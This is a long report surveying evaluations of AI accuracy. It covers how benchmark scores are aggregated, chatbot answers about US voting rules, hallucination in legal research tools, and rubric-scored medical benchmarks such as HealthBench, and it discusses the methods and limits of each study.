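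Some of the profile gap is probably due to chance. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors in the category scores can't cancel out. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 60% on every subject, and each answers 500 questions per subject. If their errors are unrelated, chance alone will produce a profile gap of about 2.5 points. The effect would be smaller if the categories were broader or if the two systems tended to miss the same questions.

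A profile gap compares two systems. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure for one system on one benchmark, called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. A high value should mean that the overall score represents the system's results across the benchmark's subdomains well. The calculation starts by giving each subdomain a closeness *K*, which depends on the distance between its accuracy *a* and the overall accuracy μ:

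*K* = exp(−((*a* − μ)/*b*)²)

The scale *b* grows with the typical spread of the subdomain accuracies and is never less than 2 points. The next step multiplies each subdomain's closeness by its share of the questions, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives each subdomain a weight *p*. With *k* subdomains,

HARMONY = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *k*

The sum is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal. HARMONY therefore falls if a benchmark has far more questions on some subdomains than on others, or if a few subdomains are much further from the average than the rest.

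The formula gives strangely high scores to some uneven systems. System A, with 90% on all ten topics, has a HARMONY of 1. System B, with 100% on nine topics and 0% on the tenth, has a HARMONY of 0.95, because nine topics share the weight equally and ln 9/ln 10 is 0.95. A system with 100% on five topics and 0% on the other five would get a 1, since every topic is equally far from the average of 50%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that HARMONY does not measure the size of the variation and recommend publishing it next to accuracy. But the ten topic scores would be more useful to anyone worried about a system like B.

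Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that it varied substantially between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others and recalculated the models' accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but it changed considerably on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by a statistically significant amount. This supports the idea that some averages depend heavily on which subdomains a benchmark favours. However, the researchers removed the most questions from the benchmarks with the lowest HARMONY, which may explain part of the difference.

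### Questions about voting in the United States

Voting rules are a good test of local knowledge because they differ between states, and often between counties, and change between elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research organisation. The researchers asked 15 practical questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then marked the answers against official sources.

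In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. The failure rate is therefore 12%, or 29% if incomplete answers count as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th instead of the 3rd.

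Accuracy also depended on the state. The three states with the lowest accuracy had quite different ranges:

| State | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 47% | 70% |
| Ohio | 30% | 83% |
| North Carolina | 27% | 87% |

A voter in Ohio or North Carolina could get much better answers by switching models, but in Arizona even the best model failed on three answers in ten. Each rate is based on only 30 answers, and the researchers asked each question once, so small differences between states or models mean little.

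The share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55% in Spanish, mostly because of incomplete answers. Every model did worse, and Muse Spark dropped to 38%. The language gap nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the models false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted these claims 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. But five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

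The researchers tested five of the models through a developer interface, not the app or website that voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that this interface may lack some of the consumer products' election safeguards. Companies have objected to tests on these grounds before. When researchers tested election answers in 2024, Meta replied that its public product would have given more accurate answers, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster. Google likewise said that Gemini might behave differently through the developer interface. The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain all the poor results, because GPT-5.5 came first through the developer interface and Muse Spark, the only model tested through its consumer chatbot, came last.

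Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also gave a failure rate of 90% for election answers, but that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources. Both figures are higher than the 12% for voting rules, but they aren't comparable with it because the questions and the counting rules were different.

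### Why some topics are harder

The best-supported finding is that models are less accurate about rules that changed recently. When Arizona officials can't match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days, which was the rule until a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. In Minnesota, models often wrote that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. When a wrong answer matches the old rule exactly, outdated information is almost certainly the cause.

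The source of the outdated information is less clear. The models may have relied on what they learned in training or found an old page through web search. Because all the models did fairly badly on Arizona, De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information about the state was hard to find. They attribute the wide range of results in Ohio and North Carolina to differences in ability between the models. Both explanations fit the results, but the researchers tested neither directly.

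Local detail plausibly affects accuracy, but the voting test cannot separate its effect from that of recent rule changes. Arizona, Ohio and North Carolina all have complicated, conditional rules that had also changed recently. The researchers chose all ten states partly because of recent changes, lawsuits or past disputes, and included no states with simple, stable rules for comparison.

The effect of language is better established, because the English and Spanish questions covered the same facts. Its cause is still uncertain. Models may have been trained on less Spanish text about American elections, but nobody measured that. The researchers also noticed literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices. In both languages, answers that cited no sources were much less likely to be complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

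The amount of available text may also explain why models refuted specific claims about past election fraud, which journalists have checked many times, more reliably than vaguer claims about voting machines or noncitizen voting. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) similarly suggests that chatbots have trouble with breaking news because little information about it is online yet. To test this explanation, a researcher would need to count how often each fact appears in the training data and compare that with accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions correctly, but that finding concerns the size of the model, not how much text it has seen on a topic.

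The voting questions and *AA-Omniscience* use only text, so neither measures how much accuracy falls when a question depends on an image. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* treats visual reasoning as a separate ability with its own tests.

### How the choice of topics changes the picture

How much variation a tester finds depends on how they divide the topics. A single "law" category can hide differences in accuracy between contract and tax questions or between jurisdictions, and a single "medicine" category can hide differences between specialties.

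Accuracy can vary widely even within a very narrow topic. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot. Officials can still count a ballot without the digits if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check. A category called "Utah identification rules" would combine good answers to people who already know about the rule with poor answers to people who don't.

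A tester can also create differences that aren't real by splitting a benchmark into many small topics, which gives chance a larger effect on each score, or by comparing benchmarks with different mixtures of topics. MMLU is a widely used test of knowledge in many subjects, and more than half of its English version is about the humanities and social sciences. In the Korean counterpart, 76.1% of the questions are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*. If a system gets 90% of technical questions and 60% of all others right in either language, it will score about 83% on a test with 76% technical questions and 69% on a test with 30%. A reader could conclude that the system is much better at Korean, when the only difference is the mixture of subjects.

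A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the mix of subjects it covers. In BenchHub's English collection, 65.1% of the questions fell outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. The model that labelled the questions chose the right subject about 87% of the time in checks, so its errors are too few to explain most of the mismatch.

Subject labels assigned by people may also miss the divisions that matter for a particular model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore group questions by how similar a model's predicted answers are, so each model gets its own set of subdomains. They checked the method on questions with known subjects, and found that fixed groups based on the wording of the questions gave similar overall results. Because two models' HARMONY values may be based on different groups of questions, a buyer who wants to compare models on a subject such as tax law still needs questions labelled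 by subject.

Bohacek and colleagues look for much finer divisions inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Software gives each feature a short label, such as "English Premier League football discussions". They then calculate the model's average mark for each feature, giving more weight to questions that activate it strongly. A low average points to a possible weakness that nobody had thought to test.

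The same method can find subjects that a set of benchmarks leaves out. Across ten common benchmarks, football and starting new conversations were among the most heavily represented concepts. For the version of Llama 3.1 studied, 314 concepts were missing from all ten, including some legal ones. However, many features have little to do with a given benchmark, and the method can't find a gap in a subject for which the autoencoder has no feature. A low average also doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors, because the questions that activate it may be difficult for another reason.

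## How accurate are AI systems in legal work?

Legal questions, like the voting questions, are difficult because the right answer depends on the place and the date. Lawyers also need sources to show a court where a rule comes from. Language models sometimes invent these sources, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a public database that lists more than 2,200 incidents involving AI hallucinations.

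Legal publishers responded with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question, so the model can base its answer on the documents instead of on its training. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations on this basis.

### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims in the spring of 2024, so its figures describe products that are now old. The researchers publicly registered their 202 open-ended questions before the test. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

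People with legal expertise marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. An accurate answer was correct and properly sourced. An incomplete one either failed to address the question or gave no sources for its main points. The results, rounded, were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
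| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

When incomplete answers are excluded, about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's. The two tools appear to have similar hallucination rates when incomplete answers are included, because most of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. Counting hallucinations per answer rather than per statement put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

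Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, objected to the first version of the Stanford study, published in May 2024, because it tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. A company spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law. The complaint was fair, but the researchers said the company had refused their repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). When the researchers later tested the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

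Thomson Reuters then objected that some of the questions were of types it "very rarely or never" saw from customers. In its own tests on the kinds of question customers ask, accuracy was about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The company's reply didn't include the test questions or the rule for calling an answer accurate, so readers can't compare the 90% with the 42%.

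The mix of question types probably doesn't explain the gap. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which are among the least typical of a lawyer's work, so dropping them would lower the scores. The general research questions may still have been harder than the ones customers usually ask.

### An answer key with gaps

In March 2026, Afane, Hariri and colleagues presented a larger test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. One question is whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. The reference answers come from a US Department of Labor survey that takes a team of attorneys more than six months to complete.

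The researchers tested the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools for comparing laws across states. These are different products from those in the 2024 study. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build. STARA divides a state's laws into sections and adds the definitions and cross-references that each section depends on. A language model then classifies each section as relevant or not.

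| System | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

An earlier study found standard retrieval to be 70% accurate, according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results give 66%. The two commercial tools therefore did worse than a generic system. Westlaw AI produced far too many false alarms (596), while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. A lawyer can discard false alarms by reading the cited sections, but has no list of the provisions a tool missed.

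The corrected score comes from a check of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms. In 135 of these cases, the state did have the provision and the Department of Labor had missed it. The omissions varied by state. Nine of Michigan's 31 reference answers were wrong, but the researchers found no omissions for Arizona or Kentucky.

Afane and colleagues did not recalculate the other systems' scores, so the 92% is not comparable with the 58% and 64%. Correcting an answer from no to yes raises the score of every system that answered yes and lowers the score of every system that answered no. The 135 corrections cover about 8% of the questions, so they could move another system's score by up to about 8 points in either direction. The researchers closely examined three questions for all the tools and found seven omissions. Westlaw AI had answered yes in five of the seven cases and Lexis+ AI in three, so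 correcting them would raise Westlaw AI's score slightly and lower Lexis+ AI's slightly. Even a gain of 8 points would leave both well below STARA.

The correction also favours STARA, because the researchers looked for omissions only where STARA's answer was yes. If both STARA and the department missed a provision, STARA is still counted as correct. But the same corrections also show how well people do at this task. The department's own survey had at least 135 wrong answers out of 1,647, so its accuracy is at most about 92%, roughly the same as STARA's.

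The commercial tools were at some disadvantage. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. Both companies promise a fifty-state survey in minutes, whereas STARA took days to complete the benchmark. How a person uses a tool also matters. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

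### Types of question and types of user

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines whether hallucination depends on what the user asks. The researchers analysed answers from eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models, to 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it.

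The system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 was the best overall. It had at least one hallucinated claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil-code answers. Its GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each, but only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated. The highest rates of answers with at least one hallucinated claim were 48% and 46%, both from systems built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

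A stricter rate in the same paper counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, but for the GPT-5 system on the civil code it is 17%, while the ordinary rate is 8%. The two rates may be based on different evidence, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

The question categories vary greatly in size, with 268 general research questions, 33 factual ones, 13 with a false premise and three that depended on jurisdiction or date. Das and colleagues left those last three out of their analysis. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR makes companies submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't do. One system's 100% hallucination rate on false-premise questions about the civil code is based on only five questions.

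The GPT-5 system did not hallucinate on any of the 13 false-premise questions, but with so few questions, its true hallucination rate could still be about 20%. In a second test, with 142 new questions written by a legal expert, it hallucinated on 31% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code. False-premise questions had the highest hallucination rate of any category for all six systems in this test on the GDPR, but for only two of the six on the civil code. The commercial tools in the Stanford study did best on false-premise questions, so it is unclear whether such questions are especially hard in general.

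The user's effect on hallucination rates is also unclear. Each question in the main set belonged to one of three types of user: a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen. With keyword search and Llama, the hallucination rate on the civil code was 26% for experts' questions and 80% for citizens' questions. With the same search and GPT-5, it was 12% for experts and 3% for citizens. Experts' questions asked for more interpretation and citizens' questions asked mostly for facts, so the results don't show whether the type of user or the type of question caused these differences.

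### The same problem in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' performance depends on jurisdiction, using 100 problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum. They removed anything that revealed where the person lived, then asked three models from late 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify and summarise a relevant law for the same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the laws.

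| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Minor hallucinations include small citation errors. For example, one model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Major hallucinations, which would matter more to an ordinary user, were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

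The gap between cities depended on the topic. On employment law, the rate of hallucinations of any kind was about the same in Sydney (41%) as in Los Angeles (43%), but on housing it was 79% in Sydney and 55% in Los Angeles. Australian employment law is largely federal, while each state makes its own tenancy law. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy statute 32 times and got something wrong every time.

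Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn more about the laws of large jurisdictions because more people write about them online. This explanation fits the Sydney results, but the researchers could not test it because they had no access to the training data. How a place organises its laws may also matter. The models cited 78 different laws for London but only 37 for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most everyday problems.

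### Colombian law

Multiple-choice questions made models look better than other formats did in the Colombian benchmark, as in the Polish medical exams. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without web access, on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' average accuracy was highest in labour law (81%) and lowest in procedural and administrative law (71%).

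The other 737 questions required written answers, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Three quarters of this score came from two model judges, which compared the facts in each answer with those in an expert's reference answer. The rest came from similarity in meaning. An answer could therefore lose marks for leaving out a point or adding one, even if everything in it was true, so a score of 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. In a separate check, which is easier to interpret, only about half of the laws that the models cited were correct, and the others were the wrong law or did not exist.

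The models ranked in almost the same order in both formats (a correlation of 0.94). A multiple-choice test is therefore an easy way to choose between models for Colombian law, but it is a poor measure of how reliable the chosen model is.

Asking several models the same question is not much of a safeguard against errors. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, which was lower than the best model alone.

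Some errors came from flaws in the benchmark. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models never received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Why a real citation isn't enough

A program can easily check whether a cited case or statute exists. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses most of what makes a legal answer reliable. They propose judging each important claim by whether it has "legal warrant", which requires that the source:

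- exists;
- supports the claim;
- applies in the relevant jurisdiction and to the user's situation;
- is in force on the relevant date;
- has the authority that the answer gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for example, is not presented as binding law.

In the paper's main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An AI system says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

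In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a genuine case, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down. It also presented an abortion standard as current after the Supreme Court had overruled it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice them.

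The question also has to make the date clear. STARA answered that Michigan uses a certain formula to calculate benefits, and cited a section that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The section is still in the state's code, and the benchmark had not specified whether expired rules counted. The researchers marked this as an error, but a clearer question might have prevented it.

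Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that checking warrant for a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Lawyers will also disagree about some claims, so their proposal includes an "unsettled" label and gives credit to a system that points out the conflict. The evidence for the method is thin so far. The pilot used 18 answers that the researchers wrote themselves, so it shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail. The researchers accept that their case would be weaker if warrant checks rarely changed the verdicts of existing tests.

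Even a perfect check of every claim could miss an important case that the answer leaves out. Williams points out that a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the research.

### When experts prefer the model's answer

Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Manrique and colleagues describe a study by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen US law professors rated short answers without knowing whether a language model or one of their peers had written them. The professors preferred the models' answers.

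This result deserves some weight because law professors would probably notice many serious errors, and because the study compared models with people, which most of the accuracy tests did not. The gaps in the Department of Labor's survey show why that comparison matters.

But a preference shows only which answer the rater thought was better. Both answers may be wrong, or the better-written one may contain an error the rater doesn't notice. A model could win 80% of its comparisons and still give the wrong deadline in one answer in ten. Taranukhin and Shwartz also cite research showing that people and model judges can favour longer or better-formatted answers whose content is no better.

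The Colombian results show a similar split. Models whose answers addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct (a correlation of −0.46). Qwen2.5 72B scored highest for relevance (0.82) but only 0.34 for correctness.

Like the model that marked the Polish medical exams, GPT-4o gave higher marks than the human experts in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). Its marks for AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam were close to the examining committee's on style and language but much higher on substance, where it largely missed the weaknesses the committee had identified. Law professors are better judges than GPT-4o, but they too would need to look up the sources to know whether the answer they prefer is correct.

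## How accurate are AI systems in medicine?

Exam questions no longer separate the best models well. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. GPT-5 got 96.2% right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 94.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Such tests also measure recall more than clinical work. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), McKinney, Vu and colleagues report that researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for a clinic. Newer tests use conversations instead, and testers mark the replies against a rubric because a medical conversation rarely has one correct reply.

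### Marking a medical conversation

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, contains 525 conversations about consultations, clinical writing and medical research. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply. The test builds on OpenAI's earlier HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the earlier test's 5,000 conversations. In that test, GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

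Every criterion has a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Negative points are for things a reply should not do, such as giving harmful advice. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, a similar test, give the scoring rule as:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets / total positive points available

A negative result counts as zero. Here is an invented example, in which a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack:

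| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what medicines the user takes | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains the reason in plain language | +5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends a drug that is dangerous here | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

Reply 1 scores higher even though it could injure the user. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory" because good points can make up for bad ones. If the penalty for the dangerous drug were more than 10 points, Reply 2 would score higher, so the ranking depends on how heavily the physicians penalised the error.

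This rule favors long replies because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a positive criterion, so HealthBench Professional has a length-adjusted score as well as a raw one. The adjustment can be large. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, lists a raw score of 50.2 and an adjusted score of 43.1 for its medical model when it answers without extended reasoning.

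### Scores for models and physicians

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the April 2026 scores:

| Who wrote the replies | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
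| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians | (none) | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

A score of 59 is the average share of rubric points earned, not the percentage of replies that were right. The conversations are also unusually hard. About a third come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. In a separate test before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated all but about 28 of the replies (99.6%) safe and accurate. Both results describe the same product, but a hospital would form a very different impression of it depending on which one it saw.

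The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. The conversations were chosen to expose models' weaknesses, which should favour the physicians and makes the models' lead more impressive. But physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation for the original HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A physician who writes three correct sentences, as they might to a colleague, may lose points for what they leave out. The result is good evidence that models write fuller replies by the rubric's standard, but weaker evidence that they make better clinical decisions.

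The newest scores, from November 2026, are not adjusted for length. KMed-31B, a fairly small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, scored 59.2 with extended reasoning, and the model NAVER built it from scored 42.0. KMed-31B's score may not be comparable with the 59.0 that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored in April, because The Decoder's article doesn't state whether the April figures are adjusted for length. If they are, the two scores are on different scales and don't show that KMed-31B has caught up.

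### OpenAI as author and competitor

OpenAI built the benchmark, ran the April test and supplied four of the seven AI entries in the table. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, and their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. If the company develops its models and writes its test around the same idea of a good answer, its models will tend to do well even without having seen the questions.

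NAVER trained KMed-31B partly on simulated consultations, which an AI model graded against rubrics. Its raw score rose by 17 points with extended reasoning, while its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. The training may have taught it to handle consultations better, to write what rubrics reward, or both.

A lone tester's mistakes can also go unnoticed. OpenAI published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

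In OpenAI's favour, the benchmark and its data are open, so anyone can repeat the test. The company also points to outside evaluations in which its models rank at the top, including Stanford's MedHELM. But Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* put Claude Opus 5.5 first in September 2026 with 61, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. Medical and health knowledge makes up only 30% of that index, and much of the rest tests general office work and reasoning.

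### General models and specialised clinical tools

Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians that search medical literature before they answer. They used the 500 MedQA questions and 500 conversations from the original HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the marker.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
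| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam. GPT-5's 97.0% is not comparable with its score of 46.2 on HealthBench Professional, which has different conversations and criteria.

In the journal's published *Peer Review File* for the study, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and the winning model, and called this "epistemic circularity". The researchers had used the clinical tools through a web browser but the general models through developer interfaces, which can change the length and content of the answers. Both benchmarks were public, so the newest models might have trained on them. No physician had checked any of the replies, and the researchers had not looked for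 harmful advice. A second reviewer asked whether it was fair to grade clinical tools designed for professionals on how they communicate with patients.

The researchers responded with a new test of 100 questions that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had sent to its private GPT service during routine care. No model could have seen these questions in training. Twelve US physicians, who didn't know which system had written each reply, rated the replies from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The new test used newer versions of the general models.

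| System | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which largely answers the objections about circularity and contamination. OpenAI's model no longer came first, although the differences among the top three were not significant. The gap between the general models and the clinical tools is much narrower than on HealthBench. The study also found no significant difference in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 questions are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

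The physicians' agreement on individual replies was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, compared with the 0.80 that Caban proposes for important decisions. But their ratings were usually within one point of each other, and each system's average combines about 300 annotations, so the ranking of the two groups is more reliable than any single rating. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, so they may suit general chatbots. UpToDate's tool refused 19% of them, which may have lowered its average.

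The first reviewer still wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench to be supplementary, which seems right. The other reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. A buyer can't assume that a tool is more accurate just because it was designed for clinicians, but these studies don't show that specialisation is useless.

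### Differences between specialties

*LiveMedBench* tests AI models on 2,756 cases from English and Chinese online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. The cases cover 38 specialties, and the benchmark breaks down its results by specialty. Software turns each physician's advice into a rubric with an average of about six criteria. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5%. Grok 4.1 scored 28.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 18.3%.

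Models did consistently better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry and oral surgery, paediatric surgery, or allergy and immunology. Yan and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more text about common conditions, but they did not test this. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because the cases average only about 73 per specialty and are spread very unevenly.

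The low overall scores should also be interpreted with caution. Each rubric reflects what a physician advised in an online discussion, so a model that gives different but equally good advice gets no credit for it. Two physicians who checked a sample of 292 criteria found 96% and 91% of them valid. On whole cases, the automated scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model judge without a rubric. A correlation of 0.54 is still low enough that many individual cases could be scored wrongly.

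Memorised cases explain little of the models' scores. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training data ended, but the largest drop was 4 points. On recent cases, access to medical literature raised GPT-5.2's score by less than half a point and raised the score of GLM-4.5, an openly available Chinese model, by about 4 points.

The type of error matters more to someone deciding how to use these systems. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in each leading model's 100 worst cases. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for at most 8% of failures. Between 35% and 48% came from neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as another illness that makes the usual treatment unsuitable. Even the best models often failed to ask for missing information before giving advice.

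### Extracting facts from patient records

Much medical work involves finding facts in a patient's record, where a reference answer usually exists. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task with questions from two national US heart registries, which collect standard data about patients and procedures. After a small pilot at one medical centre, the models answered up to 232 questions about each of 25 patients at another in the main part of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones.

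Two certified registry specialists independently answered every question, agreeing about 98% of the time, and settled their disagreements to produce the reference answers. An AI answer counted as accurate if it matched or contained the reference answer. The researchers left out the 1% of cases in which a model declined to answer.

The same results give three different averages:

| What counts equally | Accuracy |
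| --- | --- |
| Every answer | 89.6% |
| Every question | 84.0% |
| Every question with at least 20 answers | 91.5% |

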